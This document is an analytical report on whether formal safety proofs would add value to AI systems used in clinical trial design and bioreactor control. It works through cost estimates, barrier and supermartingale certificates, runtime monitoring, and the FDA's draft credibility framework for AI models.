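One way to save money is to avoid changing the protocol after the trial has begun. *The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (Getz, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2016) found that phase 3 protocols had an average of 2.3 substantial amendments, each with a median direct cost of $535,000. For phase 2, the figures were 2.2 amendments and $141,000. The study classed 45% of the amendments as avoidable. Multiplying these figures gives an avoidable cost of roughly $550,000 per phase 3 trial, or 1% to 3% of the median trial costs above. Amendments have since become more common.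 By 2024, Getz's group at Tufts University had found at least one in 76% of protocols, up from 57%.

Better designs could also save money by enrolling fewer patients. Mulcahy and colleagues compared companies' research spending with the time that patients spent in their trials, and found that each extra patient-month was associated with about $6,475 of extra spending. At that rate, a trial that follows 300 patients for a year costs about $23 million, and enrolling 10% fewer patients would save about $2.3 million. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because companies with more patients in trials also tend to have more laboratories and office staff, and a company wouldn't cut these because one trial enrolled fewer patients.

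Saving time can be worth more than either. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2024) puts the direct cost of running a phase 2 or 3 trial at about $40,000 a day and the lost sales from a day's delay at about $500,000. Finishing a phase 3 trial 30 days early would therefore save about $1.2 million in running costs and, if the drug reached the market, add about $15 million in sales. About half of the drugs that enter phase 3 reach the market, so the expected gain in sales is between $7 million and $8 million.

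That gain is less certain than the saving on amendments. It is revenue, and the company still has to pay to make and sell the drug. The company also gains only if the trial was holding up approval, so finishing one of two required trials early gains nothing if the other is late. For society, much of the money is a transfer from health services to the company, though patients get the drug sooner.

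### Recruitment, staff and paperwork

Many people who run trials think better designs would not save much money. They attribute the high costs to finding patients, paying staff, checking records and satisfying regulators, which an AI system that optimises the protocol would hardly affect.

Cost breakdowns partly support this view. An earlier study led by Sertkaya, *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (2016), attributed 15% to 22% of trial costs to medical procedures, 11% to 29% to administrative staff and 9% to 14% to monitoring visits, in which company staff check a hospital's records. Recruitment is also a common problem. Carlisle, Kimmelman and colleagues (2015) found that 19% of the more than 2,500 trials they examined, all of which closed in 2011, had either stopped because they couldn't find enough patients or finished with less than 85% of the planned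 number.

Collins, Bowman and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Magic of Randomization versus the Myth of Real-World Evidence* that excessive rules and the bureaucracy around them make trials needlessly expensive. Several of these researchers work at the University of Oxford, which ran the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments. RECOVERY had broad entry rules and short forms, and took much of its follow-up data from routine health records. About 100 days after it began, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen.

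However, RECOVERY was cheap and fast largely because of decisions in its protocol. A trial's design affects its operating costs. Requiring an extra scan creates work for the hospital, the monitor and the data staff, and a narrow entry rule can double the time needed to find patients. The critics are right that mathematically optimising sample sizes leaves most costs unchanged, but a tool that simplified the protocol could reduce many of them.

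Such a tool doesn't obviously need a proof. Kalvaci, the Lindus Health engineer, gives examples of mistakes that ordinary AI systems can find. In one, the protocol requires patients to report symptoms daily, but the trial's software reminds them only once a week. In another, a preliminary questionnaire rejects most candidates before anyone examines them. People can confirm either mistake in minutes once the AI flags it, so a proof would add little. Kalvaci also says AI may improve enrolment by 10% to 20%, but names no study for this figure and warns that results vary.

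### What a failed batch costs

There is less public evidence on manufacturing, because companies rarely publish their rejection rates or batch costs. TechnoLynx's *The Real Cost of Pharmaceutical Batch Failure and How AI Prevents It* puts the average cost of a rejected batch of a biological medicine at $500,000 to $2 million. TechnoLynx promotes AI as a way to prevent such failures, and it attributes the range to ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, without identifying the publication. The range is plausible enough to use as an example, but it is weak evidence.

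The cost of a failed batch also depends on whether the plant has spare capacity. Suppose a batch costs $2 million to make and sells for $20 million. If the plant can make another before stocks run out, the company loses about $2 million. If the plant is at full capacity and customers are waiting, the company loses the $20 million sale. Preventing failures is therefore worth most for medicines in short supply.

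The golden-batch figures in HASH's report for ARIA, 10% more yield and 30% fewer rejections, come from EY's *How to reach gold-standard operations in pharmaceutical manufacturing*. EY presents them as results from leading pharmaceutical companies but doesn't say how many plants they cover, what the plants made or what it compared them with. EY also sells advice to manufacturers. It says that the benefits grow as a plant becomes more digital and that the least advanced plants still rely on paper, so a plant could gain much of the improvement from electronic records and better monitoring.

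EY's figure for yield matters far more than its figure for rejected batches. Suppose a plant makes 100 batches a year and rejects 5. Cutting rejections by 30% raises the number of good batches from 95 to 96.5, an increase of 1.6%. Adding 10% to the yield of each batch brings the total increase in output to nearly 12%. If the company can't sell the extra medicine, it can make fewer batches, but it still has to pay for the building and most of the staff.

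### Where the $35 billion came from

HASH credits its largest figure, the $35 billion a year lost to temperature problems, to the health data company IQVIA but gives no reference. Air Cargo News' *Failures in temperature-controlled logistics cost biopharma industry billions* (2019) also credits IQVIA, and took the figure from a survey by Peli BioThermal, which sells temperature-controlled packaging.

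An earlier article, Pharmaceutical Technology's *Reducing the Risk of Pharma Air Transport* (2018), attributes the number to analysts at IMS Health, IQVIA's predecessor, in 2014, but cites an infographic from CargoSense, a company that sells shipment-tracking software. CargoSense's marketing chief gave the same figure in The Loadstar's *Puerto Rico set to achieve life science export potential*. The 2018 article also describes a $16 billion loss at the ten largest drug companies as 20 times the average company's price-to-earnings ratio, which is meaningless because a price-to-earnings ratio isn't an amount of money.

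The $35 billion estimate is more than a decade old, and the articles that repeat it trace back to companies that sell fixes for the problem and have not published a method. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives a much lower range of $2.5 billion to $12.5 billion a year for the medicines themselves. DHL's *The latest of cold chain* (2019) reconciles the two figures by adding the cost of replacing and reshipping products and investigating what went wrong, which brings the total close to $35 billion. That total is right only if these extra costs are about 2 to 13 times the value of the lost medicines.

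This uncertainty matters for the investment case because preventing 1% of losses would save $350 million a year if they total $35 billion, but $25 million at the lowest IATA figure.

HASH also cites a €4 billion annual loss from vaccine waste in Europe. The figure comes from *Tip of the Iceberg*, by Lutzmayer, Osoianu and Rosenfeld, who calculated it for Stablepharma, Rosenfeld's employer, which is developing vaccines that don't need refrigeration. The paper assumes that temperature problems spoil 16% of doses, the midpoint between 7%, derived from a World Health Organization allowance of 1% at each of seven stages, and 25%, from an Italian study of one type of vaccine. With the paper's own figures of 523 million doses a year at an average of €15 each, that spoilage comes to about €1.3 billion. The rest of the €4 billion includes vaccines that passed their expiry date, which better temperature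 control during transport would not save.

Companies can already prevent some of these losses with ordinary methods. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Brussels Airport increased its investment in pharmaceutical services by 68% in 2017, and that temperature problems and other failures fell by 45%. Milan's airport, which had gained an IATA certification for handling medicines, reported a 77% fall in irregularities over a year. About one in four respondents to the Peli BioThermal survey still did not monitor the location and temperature of their shipments, and for these companies a sensor is a more obvious next purchase than a certified AI system.

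### Separating the value of the proof from the value of the AI

The value of the proof is only the extra saving that companies make by using AI more than they would without it. A simple estimate of that value is

V = S × a × c × (u₁ − u₀) − B

where S is yearly spending, a is the share of it that better decisions could avoid, and c is the share of those avoidable costs that the AI actually catches. Adoption is u₁ with a proof and u₀ without one, and B is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the models and proofs. ARIA wanted applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The estimates below take £200 million as the minimum and assume an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, so the threshold is $260 million. They use worldwide spending, and the benefit to Britain alone would be much smaller.

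### A worked estimate for trials

In the RAND study, the 20 largest companies spent an average of $4.7 billion each on research and development in 2019, or $94 billion together. This was 74% of the spending by all the companies studied, which implies a total of about $126 billion. If trials account for slightly less than half of that, they cost about $60 billion.

The avoidable share might be 5%, with 1% to 3% from amendments and the rest from smaller or simpler trials. If the AI eliminated half of this and every company used it, the saving would be $1.5 billion a year. If 20% of trials would use the system without a proof and 30% with one, the proof accounts for $150 million of the saving. After subtracting $20 million for models and proofs, $130 million (£100 million) remains, which is half of ARIA's minimum.

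These inputs are guesses, except the spending figure, which has some basis in company accounts. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Value of the proof per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on trials | $60bn | $45bn to $75bn | £71m to £129m |
| Avoidable share | 5% | 2% to 10% | £31m to £215m |
| Share caught by the AI | 50% | 25% to 75% | £42m to £158m |
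| Extra adoption because of the proof | 10 points | 1 to 30 points | −£4m to £331m |
| Yearly cost of models and proofs | $20m | $5m to $100m | £112m to £38m |

Extra adoption affects the estimate most because so little is known about it. With the other inputs at their central values, the proof would have to raise adoption by about 19 percentage points for the estimate to reach £200 million. Persuading a few companies might be enough, since the 20 largest account for about 81% of the time patients spend in trials.

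The AI system as a whole would do much better, saving £331 million a year after costs if 30% of trials used it, which is comfortably above the threshold. ARIA's criterion is based on what mastering the problem would be worth, so trial design could meet it even if two-thirds of the benefit had nothing to do with the guarantee.

Earlier approvals would add to the total. If the FDA approves 50 new drugs a year and better designs bring each approval forward by 30 days, the extra sales come to $750 million. A 10-point increase in adoption would account for $75 million of this and raise the value of the proof to about £158 million. But that figure adds company revenue to cost savings, so it exaggerates the benefit to society.

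The estimate also assumes that one set of models and proofs can serve many trials. This is realistic for guarantees about error rates or contradictions in the protocol, but a guarantee about patients' health would need a new model for most drugs. At the central values, the AI saves 2.5% of a trial's cost, which is $475,000 for a $19 million trial and $1.2 million for a $48 million one. If building and validating a model of the disease and the drug costs more than the AI saves, the company loses money unless it can reuse the model or finish the trial sooner as well.

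### A worked estimate for manufacturing

For manufacturing, suppose that companies worldwide spend $40 billion a year making biological medicines, a figure that is purely an assumption. Suppose also that they use 400 plants, each producing 50 batches a year at $2 million a batch, the top of TechnoLynx's range.

Better control might avoid 10% of this spending, half through fewer rejected batches and half through higher yield. This counts only half of the yield improvement EY claims, because the claim has so little support. If the AI saves 30% of the avoidable cost, a plant saves $3 million a year. If each plant spends $1 million a year building, validating and updating a bioreactor model, which has to match its own cells and equipment, the net saving is $2 million per plant. If the proof leads an extra 10% of plants to use the system, it is worth $80 million a year, or £62 million.

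| Input | Central value | Range tried | Value of the proof per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on production | $40bn | $25bn to $60bn | £38m to £92m |
| Avoidable share | 10% | 5% to 15% | £15m to £108m |
| Share caught by the AI | 30% | 10% to 50% | £0 to £123m |
| Extra adoption because of the proof | 10 points | 1 to 30 points | £6m to £185m |
| Yearly model cost per plant | $1m | $0.5m to $3m | £77m to £0 |

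None of these changes reaches £200 million by itself. Reaching that figure would require adoption to rise by more than 32 percentage points, or several inputs to be better than assumed. Extra adoption again produces the widest range, but the cost of the model matters more than it does for trials because each new plant needs a model. A company that makes several antibodies with similar cells and equipment could reuse much of its model, so it would be a more promising first customer than a company with a single unusual product.

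The calculation leaves out sales that a company would have lost in a shortage. Including them could make the proof far more valuable for a few medicines. The calculation also assumes that a certified controller saves as much per plant as an uncertified one. It could save less if the proof required the controller to be more cautious. But a company might let a certified controller make changes that it would never allow an uncertified one to make, and then the share caught would rise along with adoption.

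Deloitte, by contrast, says that AI's promised reductions in drug development time and cost have not yet appeared at scale, mainly because companies run isolated pilot projects in separate departments. If Deloitte is right, a proof would raise adoption only slightly until companies connected their systems.

Developers could measure the effect of a certificate by giving similar teams the same AI system, some with the certificate and some without, and recording how many recommendations each team accepted and how long it spent checking them. If the certificate changed neither, the proof behind it would have added nothing to the AI's savings.

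## What can be proved about a bioreactor

Bioreactors are better suited to mathematical guarantees than patients are. The cells live in a closed vessel, come from the same frozen stock each time, and are monitored continuously by sensors. A plant repeats the process dozens of times a year, so engineers can correct their model after each batch. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because release tests should stop most bad batches before they reach patients.

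*Applications of Machine Learning in Biopharmaceutical Process Development and Manufacturing* (2023) describes managing the growth of living cells as the most difficult part of controlling a bioreactor. The cells also have time to change. A fed-batch culture, in which operators add nutrients but leave the product in the tank, lasts one to three weeks. A perfusion culture, in which fresh liquid flows through continuously, can last three months.

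### Mass balances and growth rates

Models of a bioreactor start from the conservation of matter. Any nutrient that enters the tank must stay there, leave or feed the cells. In a well-mixed tank, the nutrient concentration s and the cell mass x follow two equations:

ds/dt = D(s_in − s) − μx/Y

dx/dt = (μ − D)x

D is the dilution rate, the hourly flow of feed divided by the volume of liquid in the tank. The feed contains nutrient at concentration s_in, and Y is the yield, the grams of cells that grow from one gram of nutrient. The growth rate μ is the hardest part to model. *Optimal and Sub-optimal Feedback Controls for Biogas Production* (2019) uses the same equations for microbes that make fuel, because the mass balance doesn't depend on the organism.

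The usual formula for growth is the Monod equation:

μ = μ_max · s/(K + s)

Here μ_max is the fastest possible growth rate, and K is the nutrient concentration at which the cells grow at half that rate. If μ_max is 0.04 per hour and K is 1 gram per litre (g/L), cells grow at 0.02 per hour with nutrient at 1 g/L and 0.033 per hour at 5 g/L. More nutrient beyond that makes little difference to the growth rate.

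Hamster cells need more than one nutrient, and their waste is toxic to them. The simulator in *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) therefore multiplies μ_max by six factors, one each for glucose, glutamine, lactate, ammonia, temperature and acidity. Multiplying the factors also compounds their errors, so if each were 10% too high, the growth rate would be 77% too high.

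Some proofs avoid the growth rate altogether. *Hybrid Control of a Bioreactor with Quantized Measurements* (2015) adds the nutrient in the liquid to the nutrient that went into making the cells, which gives z = s + x/Y. Growth only moves material from one part of this sum to the other, so it cancels out:

dz/dt = D(s_in − z)

So z can never exceed the larger of s_in and its starting value. If the feed contains 400 g/L and z starts below that, the nutrient in the tank can never exceed 400 g/L, whatever the cells do. This bound is certain but not much use to a manufacturer who needs to keep the nutrient below 5 g/L.

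### Neural networks for the unknown rates

A hybrid model keeps the mass balances and uses machine learning for the rates that scientists can't write equations for. At each step, a neural network estimates how fast the cells grow and consume nutrients from current conditions such as temperature and lactate. The program puts these rates into the mass balances, calculates the concentrations a short time later, and repeats the process. The network's estimate of the growth rate may be wrong, but the mass balances prevent the model from predicting more nutrient than was supplied.

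This structure helps when data are scarce. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes a hybrid model that was more accurate and robust than purely statistical models when researchers tested it on 81 fed-batch runs. In one example, the statistical forecast of lactate drifted far from the measurements while the hybrid forecast stayed close. The choice of machine learning method may matter less than the balances, since another comparison in the review found no significant difference in accuracy between hybrids that used a neural network and two that used decision trees.

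In *A Hybrid Modeling Framework for Predictive Digital Twins of CHO Cell Culture* (2026), Richelle, Andersson and colleagues at Sartorius, which sells bioprocess equipment and software, report accurate predictions of cell density, antibody and important nutrients and waste products in 23 hamster-cell cultures with different feeds. But mass balances can't make up for having almost no data. In *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations* (2025), a hybrid model fitted its two simulated training runs well, but the paper warns that the model is unlikely to work well on other runs.

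A model that predicts well can still be hard to verify. *PRoTECT* (2024) presents software that builds safety certificates automatically, but only for systems described by polynomials, which are sums of powers such as s² and s³. The Monod equation is a ratio rather than a polynomial, and a neural network is more complicated still. *Learning dynamical systems with biochemically informed neural ordinary differential equations* (2026) trained networks to imitate a Monod bioreactor and then approximated them with polynomials. The fifth-order polynomials fitted better than the third-order ones, but the seventh-order ones produced negative values and the eighth-order ones couldn't be simulated. Anyone who certifies such an approximation must also prove how far it can deviate from the original model.

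### How accurate the forecasts are

Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2026), in *Multipath Adaptive Gated Bottleneck Latent ODE with Raman Data Fusion*, tested forecasts on 38 runs in five-litre bioreactors. Their models used measurements up to day 3 to predict nine variables for the rest of the run, up to about 11 days ahead. As a percentage of each variable's range, the average error of the best model overall was 14.5% for glutamine, 32% for the density of living cells and 38% for lactate.

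Forecasting is difficult largely because runs that look almost identical for the first few days can then diverge, as lactate levels often do after day 4. The method therefore finds similar past runs, sorts them into groups and produces a separate forecast for each group. The test was harder than forecasting in an established plant because the 38 runs covered 14 combinations of cell line, feed and growth medium. Peng and colleagues left out glucose because nobody had recorded when operators added it, but those times would be available with an automatic controller.

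Measuring a culture's current state is much easier than predicting how it will change. Raman spectroscopy estimates what a culture contains from how it scatters laser light. In Peng's data, it gave a reading about every 45 minutes, compared with one to three laboratory samples a day. The review *Advances in Serum-Free Suspension Culture Technology for Animal Cells and Their Applications* cites Raman models of growth, nutrients and waste with errors below 10% across bioreactors of different sizes.

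Estimates of a culture's current state can also fail when cells change their behaviour. *A recurrent neural network for soft sensor development using CHO stable pools* describes a soft sensor, a program that estimates quantities without measuring them directly. Its daily estimates matched the measurements closely overall but lagged when the cells suddenly began to reabsorb lactate or started a second phase of growth. *Multi‐Scale Hybrid Modeling to Predict Cell Culture Process With Metabolic Phase Transitions* models such changes explicitly by letting individual cells switch between metabolic phases at random.

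### Barrier and supermartingale certificates

To certify a bioreactor process, engineers only have to show that it can't cross a particular limit, or is very unlikely to. They can do this without forecasting the whole run.

A barrier certificate is a function of the process's state that is low wherever the process may start and high wherever it is unsafe. The proof shows that the function can't go from low to high as the process runs. For a limit on a single concentration, it is enough to show that the concentration can't rise when it is at the limit. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), a general version of this certificate exists whenever safe control is possible. Finding it may still be very hard.

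A supermartingale certificate allows for chance. It is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. The starting value of V is then an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. To see why, imagine 1,000 runs that start at V = 0.02, and stop each one if it becomes unsafe. The total of V across the runs starts at 20, and its expected value can't rise. Each unsafe run contributes at least 1 to that total and no run contributes a negative amount, so the expected number of unsafe runs is at most 20, or 2%.

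Suppose a disturbance has pushed the nutrient in a bioreactor up to 4 g/L. The limit is 5 g/L, and the controller is trying to bring it back to 2 g/L. Each hour, the concentration falls by 0.1 with probability 60% or rises by 0.1 with probability 40%. A suitable certificate is

V(s) = 1.5^((s − 5)/0.1)

V equals 1 at the limit. A rise multiplies V by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6/1.5 = 1, and V stays the same on average. At 4 g/L, V is about 0.017, so the chance of reaching the limit before returning to 2 g/L is at most 1.7%. That bound falls below 1 in 10,000 only if the disturbance leaves the nutrient at 2.7 g/L or lower.

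The result is very sensitive to the model. If the concentration falls in 55% of hours rather than the assumed 60%, the chance of reaching the limit from 4 g/L is about 13%.

*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) uses a looser condition that lets the expected value rise by a small amount c at each step. This makes a certificate easier to find, but the limit on risk grows with time. If c is 0.0001, the 336 hourly steps of a two-week culture add about 3.4 percentage points to that limit. Some papers, including *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025), also use the term "barrier certificate" for the probabilistic kind.

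### A feed rate that is provably safe

Manufacturers have good reason to limit glucose. In *Advanced glucose control strategies leveraging Raman spectroscopy*, a manually fed cell line accumulated lactate, survived poorly and made antibody with too much sugar attached to it. Automatically keeping glucose low reduced these problems enough to make the cell line competitive.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to keep the nutrient below 5 g/L. The figures here are invented:

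- The feed contains 400 g/L of nutrient.
- The cell mass is at least 10 g/L.
- When the nutrient is at 5 g/L, the cells grow at 0.03 per hour or faster.
- The yield is 0.4.

At the limit of 5 g/L, the cells consume at least 0.03 × 10/0.4 = 0.75 g/L of nutrient per hour. Feeding at dilution rate D adds D × (400 − 5), or 395D. The nutrient therefore can't rise past the limit if 395D is at most 0.75, so D can be up to about 0.0019 per hour, or 19 litres of feed an hour in a 10,000-litre culture. The barrier function is s − 5.

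This proof requires much less knowledge than a forecast does. It needs only a lower limit on the growth rate at one concentration. But it applies only to a continuous feed. If an operator added feed equal to a quarter of a percent of the tank's volume all at once, the nutrient concentration would immediately rise by about 1 g/L. The proof also doesn't cover the first days of the culture, when the cell mass is below 10 g/L, unless the controller reduces the feed to match.

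Suppose the cells are under stress and grow at half the assumed rate. They consume only 0.375 g/L per hour, so the highest safe dilution rate falls to 0.00095 per hour. A controller that kept to the old limit could add nutrient twice as fast as the cells used it, so the old certificate would no longer protect this culture.

Using the lower feed rate all the time could starve healthy cells. Suppose the nutrient must also stay above 1 g/L, where healthy cells grow at up to 0.02 per hour. To keep up with them, the feed must supply at least 0.02x/0.4, or 0.05x, so D must be at least 0.05x/399. A dilution rate of 0.0019 is enough only while the cell mass is below about 15 g/L. As the cells multiply, the controller has to measure them and increase the feed. It can guarantee both limits if it measures cell mass to within 20%. Some Raman models are that accurate, but a forecast made on day 3 may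 well not be.

If the cells might be either healthy or stressed, no feed rate is certain to satisfy both limits. At a cell mass of 10 g/L, healthy cells need a dilution rate of at least 0.00125 to avoid starvation, while stressed cells can't safely receive more than 0.00095. Widening the family of models, as supporters suggest for patients, therefore isn't enough unless the controller also has measurements that distinguish the two conditions.

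### What researchers have verified

Researchers have produced certificates for a range of controlled systems, most of them much simpler than a cell culture. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to navigate nine simulated rooms despite random disturbances. They broke the route into shorter tasks, trained a supermartingale certificate alongside each network, and combined the guarantees. The method requires a known model of how the system moves.

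Neural networks can also serve as the certificates themselves. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) found that neural certificates gave tighter limits on risk than certificates restricted to linear functions, because a network can approximate the true probability more closely. This could matter for living cells, whose risk is unlikely to change linearly.

Work on bioprocesses has concentrated on controllers that stay within limits in simulation. *Deep learning adaptive Model Predictive Control of Fed-Batch Cultivations* (2025) controls a textbook model of a bioreactor with four variables: cells, product, nutrient and volume. A neural network trained on 100,000 random points generated from the model's equations reproduced the model with an average error of 0.0012. Because the points did not come from experiments, this result does not show that the model describes a real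 culture.

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to control a process by trial and error. A controller that respects a limit only on average isn't good enough for this industry, according to *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020). Nutrient levels could average 4 g/L across batches and still exceed a limit of 5 g/L in many of them. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021), Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues required the controller to satisfy all its limits at once with a stated probability. They trained it on a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and made the limits stricter to allow for that uncertainty. In their case studies, the controller met the required probability even when the model differed from the process.

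The most detailed of these simulations concerns a quality attribute. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, modelled an antibody culture with 23 substances outside the cells and 126 chemical reactions. They added a filter that checks each action a controller proposes and, if it predicts a constraint violation, makes the smallest change that would avoid it. The filter reduced the average penalty for violations by more than 60%. They assumed, but did not prove, that the whole system would remain stable, and they regard some violations as inevitable when disturbances are unknown.

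So the certificates are for systems other than cell cultures, and none of the cell-culture controllers has one as strong as Dalrymple wants. The University of Birmingham project with AstraZeneca could produce such a certificate for a cell-culture controller.

### AI control in existing bioreactors

Drug companies already use models to control cells, without waiting for proofs. Bioprocess Online's *Unpacking Pfizer's Advanced Process Control Platform For Upstream Ops* (2025) is an interview with two Pfizer scientists, Shu Yang and Edwin Shen, about software the company built on top of its existing bioreactor controllers. Pfizer had connected it to more than 150 bioreactors, and more than 20 scientists had used it to run their own models.

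The software takes readings from sensors and an automatic sample analyser and often passes them through a model that sets the feed of glucose and other nutrients. Some of these models are hybrids. Yang and Shen report promising improvements in antibody yield, lactate control and reliability, but give no figures. A scientist can move a new control program from a laptop to the bioreactors within two hours. Such fast changes help development but complicate certification, because each new program would need a new proof or at least a new check.

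Pfizer was using the platform only to develop processes, not to make medicines for patients, and Yang and Shen expected the move to commercial production to be "a lengthy journey". The improvements would have to be large enough to justify new infrastructure and added complexity, and scientists would have to adopt the controls while developing a particular medicine. Neither named the lack of a safety proof as an obstacle. This is only one company's view, but it suggests that for bioreactors, such a proof may matter less than evidence that the controller leads to more or better product.

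Public money is also funding automatic control without certificates. CPI, a British technology centre, is part of a 20-month UK–Canadian project with a $2 million grant to demonstrate a bioreactor that AI adjusts using live sensor readings. The promised benefits are higher yields and lower costs, but the announcement contains no safety specification.

### Quality results that come too late

A certificate for nutrient levels does not cover the quality of the medicine. According to *Self‐Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production*, laboratory results for the main critical quality attributes can take weeks, so a two-week culture could end before the first results arrive.

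The controller therefore has to infer quality from something it can measure. Wang and colleagues' simulation requires at least 35% of the antibody to carry a sugar chain called G0. The controller estimates G0 from how fast the cells consume glucose, since faster consumption goes with less G0. A proof about glucose consumption guarantees quality only if this relationship holds for the cells in the tank.

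In the same simulation, the average economic loss without the filter was 1.43 in arbitrary units, and G0 often fell below 35%. The filter reduced the loss to 1.06, although violations were still frequent. Adding a safety margin eliminated them during the period shown, but raised the loss to 1.28 because the process ran too far from its best setting. Wang and colleagues therefore let the software adjust the margin to minimise total cost. A manufacturer with a strict safety specification couldn't do that, and would have to accept the higher cost.

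New instruments may close part of the gap. *Operationalizing digital twins in biomanufacturing through interoperable process analytical technology* sets out requirements for measuring an antibody's sugar chains while the culture is running, so that a controller could adjust them. Faster measurement would turn some quality attributes into ordinary control problems. The rest would still need a model of how conditions in the tank affect the molecule. Cameron Bardliving of the Jefferson Institute for Bioprocessing said in GEN's *Digital Twins and AI Reshape Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (about 2022) that scientists lacked the basic knowledge to make such models fully predictive.

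### Monitoring and a backup controller

Run-time checks and a backup controller, as in Dalrymple's plan, can limit the damage from a wrong model. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) calls such a backup a safety filter.

In the worked example, suppose the nutrient is at 4 g/L and the feed is at the old limit when stress halves the cells' growth. The nutrient starts rising at about 0.38 g/L an hour and passes the 5 g/L limit in less than three hours. A Raman sensor gives three readings in that time. By the third, the nutrient has risen about 0.85 g/L, roughly twice a sensor error of 10%, so the controller can react before the culture reaches 5 g/L. With one laboratory sample a day, the nutrient could reach about 13 g/L before anyone noticed.

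The backup controller could stop the feed. With no feed, the nutrient concentration can't rise, however the cells grow, so this part of the proof doesn't need a growth model. It only has to assume that the pump stops on command. The stressed cells would take more than 13 hours to use up 5 g/L, which gives staff time to investigate.

Small errors are much harder to detect, because random variation hides them. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the certificate's value will rise more than the proof allows. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, the bets can't make money on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

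They tested the monitor by changing simulated systems after certification, with 50 runs for each change. One version gives all past readings equal weight, and another gives more weight to readings from similar states. The table shows the number of runs in which each version detected the change. Where a version raised an alarm in at least half the runs, the table also shows the median delay, counted in readings.

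| Change to the system | Equal weight | More weight to similar states |
|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 (732) |
| Controller loses 5% of its feedback | 19 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Controller loses 20% of its feedback | 50 of 50 (2,241) | 50 of 50 (2,264) |

A Raman sensor that takes a reading every 45 minutes produces only about 450 readings in two weeks, fewer than any of these delays required. The delays come from systems that aren't bioreactors, so they don't transfer directly, but the earlier example has the same problem. Even a monitor designed to detect falls in 55% of hours instead of 60% would need, on average, about 580 hourly readings during disturbances to raise the alarm, which amounts to 24 days, longer than most fed-batch cultures last.

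Manufacturing has an advantage here because a plant can combine readings from successive batches and might discover such an error after several, whereas a drug developer may run only one or two large trials. Until the plant finds the error, the certificate would understate the risk. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor also only raises an alarm, and they leave connecting the alarm to a backup controller or a repaired certificate for future work.

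Switching controllers doesn't repair antibody that the cells have already made. But in a fed-batch culture, good product can dilute a small amount of bad product. If a tenth of the antibody has 25% G0 and the rest has 37%, the batch average is 35.8%, still above the 35% minimum. The backup controller therefore only has to act before too much of the batch is affected. Dilution doesn't solve contamination, because a single virus or bacterium can multiply and ruin the whole tank, and changing the feed won't remove it.

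## How the FDA judges models used as evidence about patients

The FDA usually judges whether a model is reliable enough to help answer one question, rather than approving it for every purpose. It also considers how much harm a wrong answer could do. Regulators use the term "context of use" for the exact question and the model's role in the decision. A model of how the kidneys remove a drug might be reliable enough for adjusting a dose, but not for showing that the drug works.

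The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) explains how the agency would apply this approach to AI. It covers AI that produces evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI for discovering drugs, and AI that makes a company more efficient without affecting patients or the reliability of a study.

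### The seven steps

Under the draft, a company that wants to rely on an AI model would:

1. state the question that the model will help to answer
2. define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question
3. assess the model risk
4. write a plan for showing that the model is credible
5. carry out the plan
6. report the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

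The FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home, based on laboratory results and other measurements taken before the dose. The question is who can safely go without hospital monitoring, and in this context of use the model's prediction alone determines the answer.

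Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the results of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely they are. For the imaginary drug, model influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and decision consequence is high because a patient could have the reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high.

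In another of the FDA's examples, an AI system uses images to check how full each vial of an injectable medicine is. The consequence of an error is high because a wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the AI's influence low and the overall risk medium. A company could similarly reduce the risk of sending patients home, perhaps by requiring a normal blood test several hours after the dose as well as a favourable prediction.

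The risk rating determines how much evidence the FDA wants in step 4. It may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may want to know how the model works, where the training data came from, whether they represent the patients concerned, and how well the model performs on data not used to develop it. If a person will work with the AI, the company should test the two together. The plan also covers verification of the code. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they begin testing.

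If the evidence is too weak, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, collect more development data, introduce controls that limit the harm from an error, or change the type of model. Otherwise it has to revise the context of use or abandon it.

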